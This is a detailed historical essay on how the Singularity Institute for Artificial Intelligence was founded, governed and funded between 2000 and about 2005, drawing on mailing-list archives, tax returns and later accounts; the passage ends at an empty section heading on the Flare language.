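# How the Singularity Institute grew, from Atlanta to Silicon Valley, 2000–2008

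## The people, mailing lists and plans behind the institute

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small American charity, in Atlanta, Georgia, in July 2000. They wanted it to build an artificial intelligence (AI) more capable than any human, with benevolent goals. They started with some of their own money, a few email lists and a very long plan. The institute moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2005 and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Historians of AI safety, the study of how to keep advanced AI from doing harm, are interested in the institute's first eight years because much of what MIRI later relied on dates from then: a full-time research post for Yudkowsky, the backing of the investor Peter Thiel, and a public conference called the Singularity Summit.

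The people behind the institute used "the Singularity" to mean the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence. They hoped to reach it through a seed AI, a program that starts out less intelligent than a person but can redesign itself, then use the improved design to redesign itself again. Friendly AI was Yudkowsky's name for an AI whose goals are reliably good for humanity. In spring 2001, the institute described it more technically as "goal architectures for benevolence" in an announcement on a news page of the Foresight Institute, a Palo Alto organisation concerned mainly with nanotechnology.

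The announcement was that the institute had obtained 501(c)(3) status, the US tax category for charities, which pay no federal income tax and whose donors can deduct their gifts. Such charities report their income, spending and purpose each year on Form 990, or on the shorter 990-EZ if they are small. Until 2006, the institute gave its purpose on these returns as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to Timelines' online *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

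### The founders and their money

Yudkowsky was 20 when the institute began. He never attended college, as Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* notes, and taught himself. At 17 he wrote the first version of his essay *Staring into the Singularity*. In 1998 he followed it with *Coding a Transhuman AI*, a design for the kind of program he hoped to build.

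*Yudkowsky* (2005), a blogger's copy of the Wikipedia article on the institute, describes Brian Atkins as an "internet entrepreneur" who met Yudkowsky on the Extropians email list, where both had taken part for several years. The article names no company, and the source of the Atkinses' money remains unclear. The gap matters because the couple at first paid for Yudkowsky's research post. They stopped in November 2002, citing "a long series of personal financial issues" in a message that Yudkowsky quoted to supporters in *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship* (2002).

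The Wikipedia article leaves Sabine Atkins out of its account of the founding. But Timelines lists her as a cofounder under her maiden name, Stoeckel, and she described herself as a director within two months of the founding. Her message to the Extropians list that September, *Introducing another Atkins* (2000), is the fullest description any of the three left of themselves from that year. She was 30, came from Fürth in Bavaria, and had worked as a foreign language correspondent. She had moved to the United States in July and was switching to web development and system administration. She had read the list since the end of 1998 but had hardly posted, and had met Brian there.

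So one email list brought together the institute's theorist, its first donors and its first directors.

### Three email lists

The Extropians list belonged to the Extropy Institute, a group of technological optimists who looked forward to very long lives, space travel and minds copied into computers. In *The Tomorrow People*, a cover story for Britain's *Observer*, McClellan (1995) treated them as comic, describing a "boundlessly optimistic Californian cult" whose members wanted to live for ever and privatise the oceans. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who later directed research at the Singularity Institute, expressed misgivings about the philosophy in *The Extropian Creed* (2000). He also wrote that the group's magazine had several thousand subscribers before it moved to the web in 1997, and that the group's followers included Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research.

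The archive's *Extropians* index shows that the list carried 1,633 messages in August 2000, more than fifty a day, on topics from gene therapy and gun laws to "Fish in Space". Through it, an organiser could reach readers who did not need persuading that the subject was worth discussing. Yudkowsky later assumed that an article needed at least 1,000 actual readers to produce one person who would help, and that an audience already at ease with futuristic ideas might produce ten times as many. Brian Atkins (2000) told members that October that the list's debates had also made at least some AI researchers "more awake" to the problem of friendliness.

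In *NOW*, a message to the Extropians on 23 March, Yudkowsky (1999) asked for a separate, restricted list where people could discuss business and reveal their personal finances. He said he would set one up himself if nobody offered to host it by Sunday. He announced the new Singularitarian list on 5 April. Yudkowsky (1999) explained in *LIST* that it was a response to three complaints about the old one: too little talk of what to do now, nobody with the resources to do it, and too many poor posts.

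Under the mailing list's rules, Yudkowsky would approve every member himself. He offered places to people with "time, brains, influence, or money". Because the movement had plenty of brains and little money, he would relax the standards for "any random millionaire" with a passing interest. Applicants were to state what resources or skills they would bring. His full topic list set out subject-line tags for business proposals, projects, and requests or offers of mundane help such as web space. He barred general discussion of philosophy, ethics and whether a given future was desirable, and sent anyone who wanted it back to the Extropians.

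It is hard to tell whether any millionaire took up the invitation, because members were to treat posts as semi-confidential. But the list gave Yudkowsky a first audience for his plans. He told its members about an early form of *The Plan to Singularity* on 17 September 1999, more than three months before he published it. Histories usually date the list to 11 March 1999, as does Timelines. The date comes from the list's charter, which gives it as "Sunday, March 11th", but that day was a Thursday. The announcement set the launch for 11 April, which was a Sunday, so the charter almost certainly has the wrong month.

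SL4, the mailing list that later mattered most to the institute, carried its first message on 6 February 2000. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", from Yudkowsky's idea that people cannot think clearly about technology too many "shock levels" beyond what they already know. A participant's memoir, *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, describes SL4 as an offshoot of the Extropians list for the most shocking material, especially AI with general abilities. Its early readers included people in the software business, such as Greg A (2000), who signed his posts as chief executive of a firm with the slogan "Giving Business A Mind Of Its Own".

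Yudkowsky ran SL4 more strictly than the Extropians list was run. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky (2002) called it a "topic focus" list and not a "free speech" one, and its members preferred advanced topics to going over the basics again. That made it a good place to find helpers, since anyone who stayed had already absorbed the premises. The two lists still overlapped heavily. In her introduction, Sabine Atkins greeted Samantha Atkins (no relation), a software developer whose posts she had read on SL4 and whom she remembered from a session Yudkowsky gave on his plan. SL4 also held its first online chat on the Extropy Institute's server.

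### An institute on paper

The idea of an institute is slightly older than the Singularitarian list. In his March 1999 message, Yudkowsky listed the things that needed doing, and the first was a foundation to turn *Coding a Transhuman AI* into working code. "A few $M in seed money" would pay him or other competent people to finish the design, pay someone to ask Silicon Valley's tycoons for more, and support a website to recruit programmers on the scale of the Manhattan Project. He also wanted a general "Singularity Foundation", like the Extropy Institute, that could take donations and perhaps later give awards and hold events.

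On 1 September, Yudkowsky (1999), in *History of ExI and Foresight?*, asked the Extropians for accounts of the early days of the Extropy and Foresight institutes. He wanted to know who founded them, how large the first group was, where the early funders came from, how the founders found volunteers and what the volunteers did, when the groups incorporated as nonprofits, and what their charters contained. He wrote that readers could guess why he was asking but should not take it as a promise. The answers probably did not satisfy him. In the plan he published four months later, he complained that sample histories of nonprofits were "amazingly difficult to find on the 'Net", and the only budget he cited for comparison was Foresight's, which was $404,000 in 1997.

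Yudkowsky (2000), in *SITE*, announced the plan to the Extropians on 1 January. The plan was as long as a book, at 403 kilobytes of text, and set 2010 as the target for a seed AI, in the hope of building one before nanotechnological weapons were developed. The surviving copy of *The Plan to Singularity* (2000) is a revision from April 2001, so some of it may have been written after the institute was founded. Most of the text in the chapters on the institute is probably older than that, since their headings match the contents list he posted in January 2000 and one passage refers to "now, in 1999".

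Yudkowsky laid out four stages of growth. The institute would move from one to the next based on funding, not time or progress, and should skip any stage it could. He said that even the order of magnitude of the sums was a guess.

| Stage | Money | Work | Premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeleton | $1,000 to $12,000 in legal costs | Obtain nonprofit status and a board; apply for grants; look for a major donor | None, perhaps a small website |
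| Short term | About $100,000 to $1 million | At least two full-time developers on one or two projects | Probably staff homes |
| Mid term | About $10 million | Development teams, professional writers, a paid recruiter, conventions | Central offices |
| Long term | $100 million to $1 billion or more | Large-scale research, publicity and subsidiary projects | Silicon Valley offices and a small nanotechnology laboratory |

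Yudkowsky estimated that reaching the short-term stage would take about $100,000 to start, and $300,000 in hand to be sure of lasting three years. Of the two developers, one would work on a programming language called Flare and Yudkowsky would work on an AI architecture called Aicore. With only $30,000, they could launch the effort and hope to attract more money, returning to part-time work if they didn't. With no money, the project would rely on three potential part-time volunteers, and progress would be slow.

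He expected the early money to come from private foundations and wealthy individuals, mostly in Silicon Valley. Foundations are easier to approach because they publish what they fund, but they usually tie a grant to a particular project. Individuals are harder to win over but far more useful, because the institute could spend their gifts on whatever mattered most at the time. The main strategy was to find at least one donor rich enough that "we simply don't have to worry". He did not count on small gifts because he had gathered that even charities that solicit them get about 80% of their money from a few large donors. He saw no point in paid memberships, which he considered another barrier to joining in.

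Yudkowsky argued for a charity rather than a company. He thought a start-up would take too long and would probably fail, and that venture capitalists would insist on keeping the software proprietary, which would give the project ten paid developers instead of one paid developer and a thousand volunteers. He also doubted that investors would accept a venture whose purpose was to end the human condition, with profit as a side effect. Charity status also made it easier to get grants, since foundations rarely give to other kinds of organizations.

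In the plan, Yudkowsky worried most about the board. His "nightmare scenario" was a group of funders who liked the idea of the Singularity but, once faced with a working seed AI, lost their nerve or began to meddle with its design. He wanted the AI's engineers to make the decisions about it. As a safeguard, he planned to make the institute easy to leave. Staff contracts would let people quit together and take their work elsewhere, and the institute would publish its accounts and salaries so that a rival group could start up from the same information. This was an odd way to design a charity, because a charity's directors are legally responsible for what it does.

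He also believed that the law barred employees from making up the whole board, and that California limited them to 49% of the seats. This was a problem because he could think of two people he wanted as directors, himself included, and both would probably be on the payroll. He wondered in passing whether an advisory board without legal power might lend the institute credibility, and the institute set one up in 2004.

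The first step was to find a founder, who would file the tax returns, telephone foundations, talk to donors and the press, and find the rest of the board. Yudkowsky was "extremely reluctant" to be that person. He saw his task as writing the AI, thought he lacked the temperament to found an organisation, and invited anyone with the right mix of drive and charisma to get in touch. The next steps were the legal work, a real board, a first project and the money to pay for it. The board could meet online, since likely candidates lived all over the world.

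He was wary of relying on volunteers. He thought people could donate small amounts of time, but anyone working full-time should get a salary if there was money for it. He argued that asking for large sacrifices used up supporters' willpower as a substitute for money, and he would do it only as a last resort.

On 1 September 2000, after the institute's founding, Yudkowsky marked large parts of the plan obsolete, including much of its technical strategy. He now thought a seed AI might need fewer resources than he had supposed, so a private team would write it, without an open-source community or a new AI industry around it. That month Natasha Vita-More, another member of the Extropians list, asked whether the institute would study the Singularity or promote a belief system. Yudkowsky answered, in a message that Brian Atkins (2000) quoted, "Neither. We're here to build the superintelligence."

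### The sources and their faults

The sources for the institute's history are mailing list archives, its own bulletins, its tax returns and participants' later writing. The archives are closest to the events but incomplete. The Extropians list once admitted only paying members, and nobody archived its early messages, as Yudkowsky (1999) was horrified to learn that June. The index for August 2000 includes messages dated 1996 and 2036. Tax returns are the best evidence on money, though they usually give totals without reasons. Later accounts come largely from insiders or sympathisers. The 2005 Wikipedia text, for instance, describes 2002 as the institute's best year yet, with funding doubling annually, but omits the Atkinses' withdrawal that November. On his website, Yudkowsky now tells readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of "a different person" who happens to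 share his name.

Old documents also survive in altered copies. Commenters on *timeline of major eliezer yudkowsky publications*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asked how an essay from 1996 could mention an institute founded in 2000, and one of them pointed out that the earliest available copy was an update from 2000. The surviving copy of the institute's 2004 bulletin has web addresses at intelligence.org, a domain the institute adopted only in February 2013, so somebody edited the text more than eight years after it first went out. Only the links may have changed, but anyone quoting the bulletin should check its dates and sums against a tax return or a mailing list message from the time.

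## Incorporating a charity and choosing its first board, 2000–2001

By June 2000 Yudkowsky had moved from Chicago to Atlanta. In July he, Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel incorporated the institute in Georgia. None of them seems to have explained why they chose that state. Convenience is a likelier reason than a comparison of state laws, though Yudkowsky had considered such laws in his plan, where he doubted that any state would let him fill a board with staff.

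Incorporation gave the institute a legal existence separate from its founders. A corporation can open a bank account, sign contracts and pay people in its own name, and its directors do not normally have to cover its debts. It can also apply to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, for recognition as a charity. The founders wanted to start paying people almost at once. On 2 August Yudkowsky (2000), in *Research Fellowship rules?*, asked the Extropians what paperwork a fellowship required, because several people had advised the institute to avoid having employees.

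### The founding date

Sources give different days for the institute's founding. Its own About page, as quoted in Timelines, gives 27 July 2000 and names all three founders. The 2005 Wikipedia text that survives as *Yudkowsky* gives 22 July and names only Yudkowsky and Brian Atkins as founders. The institute's first tax return, a 990-EZ for 2000, gives only "July 2000".

The articles of incorporation, the document that creates a corporation, would settle the matter. The Wikipedia article once linked to them and to the bylaws, the institute's internal rules, but the links are missing from the blogger's copy. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* page has tax returns back to 2000 and a number of policies, but neither founding document.

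The Singularity Institute was very probably incorporated on Thursday 27 July 2000, rather than Saturday 22 July. A Georgia corporation normally begins to exist when the secretary of state files its articles, and government offices rarely file papers at weekends. The founders may have signed the papers or agreed to go ahead on the 22nd, or the Wikipedia editors may have made a mistake. The editors were certainly wrong to leave out Sabine Atkins. MIRI still credits her as a founder in its own account of its history, which Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, has copied.

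### A website, then donations

The institute's first website was probably online by 2 August 2000. When Yudkowsky asked about fellowships that day, his email signature included the address of a page at singinst.org, the institute's domain. The site is usually dated to 14 September, when the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, first saved a copy.

In his plan, Yudkowsky wanted the institute to "put up a flag" that supporters could find, even if it had no money. He thought this would attract "fire and forget" donors, presumably people who would send money without asking for any further part in the work. But the institute did not open to donations until more than eight months after incorporation. Until the IRS ruled on its status, it could not promise donors that their gifts would be tax-deductible.

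On 8 April 2001, in *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!*, Yudkowsky (2001) told the Extropians that the institute had become a 501(c)(3) public charity and was taking donations by cheque or PayPal. Longterm Wiki's copy of the charity's entry at ProPublica, an American news organisation that publishes tax returns, also dates the exemption to April 2001. In *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, a longer notice for the Foresight Institute's readers, Yudkowsky added that donors could pay by credit card and invited readers to a session on the Singularity at Foresight's gathering that weekend. The institute therefore began asking for money just before some of its most likely donors met.

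Being a public charity mattered as much as the tax deduction. US law divides 501(c)(3) organisations into public charities and private foundations. Foundations face tighter rules and usually make their grants to public charities, so an institute that wanted foundation money needed to be a public charity. When Yudkowsky wrote his plan, he did not know what determined an organisation's classification, but he guessed that it had to do with the ratio of assets to spending. In earlier drafts he had worried that a charity with only a few large funders might be classed as a foundation, but he decided that this "shouldn't be a problem".

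His first worry was closer to the law. The usual test depends on how much of a charity's support comes from the general public, and it counts only a small part of any one donor's large gifts towards that share. An institute funded by the Atkinses alone would have found the test hard to pass over the years. Yudkowsky had ruled out small gifts as a serious source of income, but they helped protect the institute's legal status.

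Two of his other legal worries were largely unfounded. The law did not force him to set up separate institutes for research and publicity. He had wondered whether it would, because he had noticed that Foresight and the Extropy Institute were educational charities, while his would be a scientific one. The legal designation on ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* page covers both scientific and educational purposes. Public charities may lobby, within limits, but he also believed that a charity would lose its status if it lobbied politicians, so he expected to need a separate "Singularity Outreach Committee" the first time anyone wanted to talk to a member of Congress.

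### "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence"

The institute's early tax returns listed its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". This committed the institute to making something, but did not include research, education or warning the public, the activities by which most people would recognise a scientific charity.

Although the institute's long-term purpose was to design, develop and teach a seed AI, donors in spring 2001 were paying for theory, in the hope that a program would follow. Yudkowsky wrote in his notice to Foresight's readers that the institute "currently analyzes" seed AI, Friendly AI and the Singularity, and that it was starting to urge other AI projects to adopt Friendly AI. Ten days after announcing the tax exemption, he released a draft of *Creating Friendly AI*, a book-length work on how to give an AI benevolent goals.

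The founders deliberately kept the institute's purpose narrow. In September 2000, Brian Atkins passed on Yudkowsky's remark that they were there to build the superintelligence, and added that somebody else was handling the "other stuff". He meant John Smart, whose website, Singularity Watch, would spread and track ideas about the Singularity, support research on it and eventually hold conferences. In its first weeks the institute was content to leave conferences to others, and it did not help start one of its own until 2006.

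In the same message, Yudkowsky defended the decision to build. He argued that the purpose of rational analysis is to choose a course of action, "not to impress the world with ...". He considered the institute's course significantly more promising than any other available. He did not describe the alternatives there, and the board members were unlikely to press him for them.

### Three founders in every role

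The first directors were Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and, almost certainly, Yudkowsky. Brian signed his September message as "Director", and Sabine gave herself the same title that month. Both were still on the board in November 2002, according to the message from Brian that Yudkowsky quoted to supporters.

The evidence that Yudkowsky sat on the board is indirect. He signed as "Research Fellow", but he was one of the three people who incorporated the institute, and in the plan he had called himself a "nearly certain" member of its future board. The institute treated him as an officer in its tax returns from 2002 onwards, though an officer of a charity need not be a director.

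The board had three members, fewer than he had expected to need. He had read on the web that a charity must have a chair, a vice-chair, a treasurer and a secretary, but then noticed that Foresight had only three directors. The size also helped with his fear that the law would keep staff off the board, because one paid researcher among three directors would have met the 49% limit he had cited for California, as long as the Atkinses drew no pay.

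Between them, the three supplied most of the money, governed the charity and did its research, which made decisions quick. By 1 September 2000, five weeks after incorporation, Yudkowsky had declared much of the published strategy obsolete, and he did not have to win over directors who had joined because of it. He also did not have to persuade anyone on the board that the Singularity was a serious subject. In the plan, he had wanted the chair and a majority of the board to believe this, and probably every member of the first board did.

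Yudkowsky had feared a board of funders who would lose their nerve when the AI was ready, and this board was close to that. The Atkinses were funders and held two of the three seats. In the plan, he had asked who should make the deepest decisions about the AI and answered, "Well, me, of course", before settling on whoever understood the program best. But the couple could have outvoted him on the AI's design or stopped paying him, so his independence in 2000 depended mostly on their agreeing with him.

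When the Atkinses withdrew their support in 2002, Brian stressed that the reason was "solely" financial and that the couple still thought the institute well worth helping. A director with no ties to the others might have asked two years earlier what would happen to the only researcher if his patrons ran short of money. Such a director could also have asked whether the research was making progress, or how anyone would know if it wasn't. Donors could ask these questions too, but they couldn't vote on the board's decisions.

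The other outside checks were weak. Charities must let the public see their tax returns, and MIRI now posts one for every year since 2000, but the earliest outside accountant's report on the same page is for 2012. Small charities often go without such reports because of the cost, so the gap doesn't suggest wrongdoing. It did mean that the three founders, two of whom were a couple, were largely left to check one another's work.

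### Why the AI would not be open source

The biggest decision of the first year was who would write the AI. In the plan, Yudkowsky had argued for open source, in which anyone can read a program's code and offer changes. He thought a true mind was too complex for any one project with a realistic budget. He expected an open project to attract free labour, testing and ideas from its users, as the operating system Linux had. Each good idea would draw in more programmers, whereas in a closed project it would only use up more money.

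He dropped that strategy in 2000, after working on a new version of *Coding a Transhuman AI*. He now expected a private team to write the seed AI in three stages, and kept open source as a fallback in case the problem proved harder than he hoped.

The fullest explanation came in July 2001, when a member of the Extropians list who posted as "Reason" asked why the institute had no project on SourceForge, a website where programmers share open-source work. Reason suggested that ten or twenty part-timers could start under the institute's guidance. Yudkowsky replied that open source did not suit an AI with general intelligence, for three reasons:

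1. Open source works best when people already understand the thing they are building. The programmers who wrote Linux were making a new version of Unix, an operating system that already existed in several forms.
2. An open project struggles to attract anyone until it has running code that does something impressive. A general AI might need an enormous amount of code before it could do anything at all.
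3. Open-source programmers work far apart and only roughly in step. An AI would probably need a very close-knit team, above all at the beginning.

He said he had learned this from reading Eric S. Raymond, the best-known advocate of open source, but the surviving copy of the plan cites Raymond's essays to support the opposite conclusion.

Reason was not convinced by the first point. He argued that a project needed only a mostly finished high-level design, and that the organisers could then divide the work repeatedly until each piece was small enough to code. Yudkowsky answered that a mind would be "just a little bit more complicated than that". A part-time volunteer might write a part of the AI that had clear boundaries, but as a member of a closed project. The rest would demand continuous creativity and deep understanding from everyone on the team, and he expected the problem to grow as they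 worked on it.

This is a reasonable argument against letting a crowd write the core of an AI that nobody yet knows how to design. Reason's method depends on a finished design, and the institute did not have one. But the choice was less concrete than it sounds, because the institute had no private team either. In August 2000 Yudkowsky had written that a coding project with several programmers "won't be for a while yet", and a year later he was still the only researcher. He also kept publishing his theories, so outsiders could criticise the ideas even if they would never see the code.

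All three reasons are about getting the program written. Reason had asked whether outside help might damage the mission, which was an obvious opening to talk about safety, but Yudkowsky did not argue in either reply that publishing the code of a self-improving AI could be dangerous.

Making the code private also weakened his safeguard against a meddling board, which was the engineers' freedom to leave together. The directors of an open project could not have stopped them by withholding the code, because everyone would already have it, but leaving with a private program would depend on what the engineers' contracts allowed them to take.

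Yudkowsky did allow for open-source tools. On 23 July 2001, eleven days after his exchange with Reason, the institute launched Flare, the programming language from his plan, as an open-source project led by Dmitriy Myshkin. According to the 2005 Wikipedia text, the institute quietly shelved it within a year, after deciding that inventing a language for AI only showed how little they understood the theory behind the problem. Timelines dates the official cancellation to 2003, so work may have stopped well before anyone announced it. If the Wikipedia account is right, Flare failed for the first reason Yudkowsky had given in that exchange, which was that its designers did not yet understand what they were building it for.

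## Paying for one full-time researcher, 2001–2004

While the institute had no programming team, its main expense was Yudkowsky's time. In August 2000 he chose to be a fellow rather than an employee or a contractor, because that best described what he would be doing. A member of the Extropians list warned him that the tax authority looks at what two parties do, not what they call it. Yudkowsky replied that he knew this and had chosen the word after comparing the legal differences.

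The Atkinses paid for Yudkowsky's fellowship at $24,000 a year and let him live rent-free on property they owned. When he later had to price the whole arrangement, he guessed that replacing it would cost about $32,000 a year, which values the housing at about $8,000. This was less than the budget in his plan, which had worked out to $50,000 a year per developer.

### The Atkinses withdraw

On 7 November 2002 Yudkowsky relayed a message from Brian Atkins that he and Sabine could no longer support the institute "materially", but would keep their seats on the board. Brian added that the news should not affect the institute's plans or the donations in its main fund, and that only the fellowship, which paid for the institute's one researcher, would need another source of money.

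Yudkowsky told supporters that he was in no immediate trouble. He had some savings, and an earlier major donor, whom he did not name, had given enough to cover the four months from November 2002 through February 2003. He thought he could survive on $24,000 a year without the free housing, but would probably have to give up conferences. If no more money came, he would live on his savings until they reached a "danger point", then look for a job that left him enough energy to do some work on the Singularity. He would count that as a failure, because he did not believe anyone could realistically do the work part-time.

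His plan relied on one rich donor, and the Atkinses had come closest to filling that role. When their finances failed, the institute had only enough money to cover four months of expenses.

### Foundations or individuals

By November 2002 Yudkowsky had little hope of funding from the big foundations. He said that most of them defined their interests too narrowly for a "maverick, category-defying" project, that their funding cycles would delay any money by many months, and that their committees consisted of people "afraid of looking foolish to each other".

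He thought a small foundation was a better prospect, if one or two founders controlled it and could decide quickly without answering to anyone. He also asked about donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity from which the donor recommends grants. The only organisation he named as a good prospect was Ashoka, which supports individual social entrepreneurs. He had already asked someone to consider nominating him, and begged the list not to spoil his chances by flooding Ashoka with nominations. But he considered individuals the most likely source of money. He asked supporters to suggest people they might actually be able to reach, rather than someone like Bill Gates.

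These were sensible judgements for a man with four months' pay. The complaint about timid committees is harder to accept, because a committee could have had better reasons than timidity to refuse. Yudkowsky wrote that the fellowship had made "substantial progress" in building a Singularity movement and developing the theory of Friendly AI, but his appeal listed no results and set no dated goals.

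Hal Finney, a member of the Extropians list, noticed the gap within hours. He advised Yudkowsky to list what he had accomplished in the past year or two, compare it with his earlier goals, and set new goals for the next 12 to 24 months, since anyone thinking of funding him would want to see that. Finney also urged him again to get a degree, as Eric Drexler, a founder of the Foresight Institute, had needed one too. He wrote that credentials often count for more than the quality of ideas.

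Yudkowsky had written that foundations were now a better prospect because the institute had a "specific subproject" that needed money. Finney also asked what this subproject was. Yudkowsky (2002) replied in *The nature of academia* that it was the fellowship itself, since it had a clear budget and could start at once. The fellowship was an existing project that had lost its funding. Foundations do like a defined budget, but this one did not specify what the researcher would produce.

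Other members disagreed about the degree. Rafal, in a message John Grigg quoted two days later, did not think a doctorate would help. He recommended detailed, well-referenced writing in the style of a grant proposal, and experiments to show that the AI was reaching interim goals. Supporters were still giving similar advice in October 2004, when Jeff Medina pointed out on SL4 that doctoral students receive living stipends, that many journals review papers without knowing who wrote them, and that a few universities award doctorates for work already published.

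A doctoral stipend would have covered Yudkowsky's living costs for at least a few years. But he had never attended college, so he would usually have needed an undergraduate degree first, which students generally pay for. There was a shorter route to a doctorate through published work, but he did not yet have enough publications. His choice to keep raising money for himself was therefore less stubborn than it may have looked to his advisers, though it left the institute without the outside review a university would have provided.

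### Whose money could pay him

Yudkowsky explained in his November appeal that he was both a research fellow and a director. For that reason, the institute would pay him only from donations that the donor had specifically released to the fellowship fund. This was a "voluntary, self-imposed policy" rather than a legal requirement, and a donor who wanted to support him only had to say so.

The rule dealt with a plain conflict of interest. Yudkowsky had a vote on how the institute spent its money, and the two other directors known from that time were his former patrons. Without the rule, the board could have made up his lost pay from donations meant for other purposes. But the rule also meant that the institute could have money in its main fund while its only researcher lived on his savings.

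The institute's tax returns for 2002, 2003 and 2004, which give a partial check on this arrangement, all show grants to Yudkowsky for work on AI. The institute noted on the returns that it had used no public funds for his grants, because he was also an officer. The most thorough outside review of the institute's returns is Brandon Reinhart's *SIAI—An Examination* (2011). Reinhart had no connection with the institute, but he had pledged it a donation before starting and decided by the end to give more.

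That note is broader than the rule he had described to supporters. Under the rule, any member of the public could pay for the fellowship by releasing a gift to it, and in 2004 the institute asked the public to do so. The note and the rule are consistent only if "public funds" meant general donations that nobody had released. The institute also described his pay inconsistently, calling it a "subsistence salary" in its 2004 bulletin but reporting it to the tax authority as grants until 2006.

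The returns also show that somebody kept paying after the four months ran out, but not who. By 30 April 2003, two months after the stopgap ended, Yudkowsky was writing to SL4 about the institute's need for an executive director and for extremely bright programmers, according to Timelines, so he was probably not about to give up full-time research. Most likely, a few supporters, perhaps including the donor who had covered the winter, released gifts to the fellowship. The money is less likely to have come from a foundation, because an undated version of the institute's About page, quoted in Timelines, describes the institute as "funded solely by individual donors".

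### What small gifts were worth

Yudkowsky had dismissed small gifts in his plan, but the institute began asking for them before the Atkinses withdrew. When it relaunched its website on 1 October 2002, it added a page called "Why Small Donations Matter", which Yudkowsky (2002) announced to the Extropians in *Major site upgrade at singinst.org*.

The first issue of the institute's bulletin, *The SIAI Voice by the Singularity Institute*, from May 2004, shows the results. In it, the new executive director, Emerson (2004), thanked every donor of the previous two months by name and amount, except one anonymous donor. The table compares those gifts with the old fellowship of $24,000, assuming that each monthly donor kept giving for a year.

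| Donor | Gift | Value over a year | Share of the old fellowship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edwin Evans | $7,000 once | $7,000 | 29% |
| Jason Joachim | $150 a month | $1,800 | 7.5% |
| Mikko Rauhala | $1,200 once | $1,200 | 5% |
| David Hansen | $100 a month | $1,200 | 5% |
| Anonymous and Michael Wilson | $200 each, once | $400 | 1.7% |
| Jason Abu-Aitah, Aaron McBride and Ashley Thomas | $10 a month each | $360 | 1.5% |

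The five monthly pledges came to $280 a month, or $3,360 a year, which was 14% of the fellowship. Evans's single gift was more than two years of these pledges. Joachim and Hansen supplied nearly nine-tenths of the monthly money. The other three donors gave $10 a month each, which together would have paid Yudkowsky for five or six days a year.

To pay for the fellowship with $10 pledges alone, the institute would have needed 200 of them. By Yudkowsky's later rule of thumb of 1,000 readers for each helper, it would have had to reach 200,000 people, or perhaps 20,000 futurists, and its email lists reached far fewer.

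Yudkowsky had earlier guessed that charities get about 80% of their money from a few large donors. At his own institute, Evans and Rauhala gave roughly 90% of what came in during March and April. Evans kept giving, and MIRI now lists him among the contributors who have each given at least $500,000. His gifts brought in more than the institute could realistically have raised through $10 pledges.

Small gifts still helped the institute remain a public charity, because one donor's gifts counted as public support only up to 2% of the charity's total support over four years. If the institute had taken in $100,000 in that time, only $2,000 of Evans's $7,000 would have counted, but all of the $10 pledges would have. Donors abroad had no use for an American tax deduction, and in 2004 a volunteer, Michael Roy Ames, formed a Canadian branch so that Canadians could claim tax relief at home.

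### The 2004 challenge grant

In the same bulletin Emerson announced plans for a challenge grant, in which large donors promise to match what other people give, up to a set limit. The institute wanted $10,000 in matching pledges. If other supporters gave as much, it would raise $20,000, enough to pay for ten months of the old fellowship. The appeal would run for 90 days once the pledges were in place. Joachim, already the largest monthly donor, had promised the first $2,000.

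All the money was for Yudkowsky's pay. Emerson's justification was that the institute would not start building an AI until the theory of Friendly AI was sufficiently complete, and Yudkowsky was the person developing that theory. The institute also satisfied its own rule by naming the purpose in advance, because anyone who gave in response to the appeal was releasing the gift to the fellowship.

The appeal ran from July to October and raised $35,000, according to the 2005 Wikipedia text that survives as *Yudkowsky*, which cites no source for the sum. *Singularity Institute* (2011) gives the same figure, but it is a later copy of the same Wikipedia article, so it isn't independent confirmation.

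A total of $35,000 is possible, but a full match under the announced terms would have produced only $20,000. Either the institute found more matching money over the summer, people gave more than the donors had agreed to match, or the editors counted other gifts from the same months. The figure is consistent with the institute's bank balance. Adding the roughly $9,000 from March and April makes $44,000, and the institute ended the year with about $32,450, so it would have spent at least $11,700 in 2004, less than half a year's fellowship at the old rate. A much smaller total would fit the balance just as well, so the figure is best treated as an estimate by the institute's supporters.

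If the total is right, the appeal raised enough to pay for almost 18 months of the fellowship at the old rate, or 13 months at the $32,000 a year that Yudkowsky had thought realistic. The institute used the method again in December 2005, when Peter Thiel agreed to match gifts up to $100,000.

### The accounts to the end of 2004

Reinhart found that the institute took in more than it spent in every year from 2002 to 2007, so it must have held less at the end of 2002 and 2003 than the $32,450 it had at the end of 2004. This limits how much the rule about released gifts could have mattered. Even if the board had given Yudkowsky the whole main fund when the Atkinses withdrew, the money would probably have supported him for a year at most.

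The institute's 2004 return understates its closing balance by $4.65. It lists $32,445.76, but the return's figures add up to $32,450.41, which the institute used as its opening balance for 2005. Reinhart mistakenly put the difference at $4.86.

The Wikipedia text's claim that funding had doubled every year since the institute began is much weaker than it sounds, because it comes at the end of the account of 2002 and so covers two increases at most. The institute existed for only five months of 2000 and did not open to public donations until April 2001. Income could easily have doubled from 2000 to 2001 just because the second period was longer and the public could donate. The comparison of 2001 with 2002 is also uneven because public fundraising ran for only part of 2001.

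The doubling probably did not continue, either. Even if the institute received only $24,000 in 2002, the price of the old fellowship, two more doublings would have brought its income to $96,000 in 2004. With that much, it would probably not have needed a public campaign to find $10,000 in matching pledges. Reinhart describes donations as growing steadily, with a marked increase only from 2006.

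## Organising volunteers and hiring the first staff, 2002–2005

The institute could barely pay Yudkowsky, so for more than three years it had to rely on volunteers for almost everything else. Most of the evidence about these volunteers comes from Yudkowsky, who posted requests for help on mailing lists, and Tyler Emerson, who became executive director in March 2004. Both wanted volunteers' help, so they had an interest in making the work sound lively.

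### The Flare programming language

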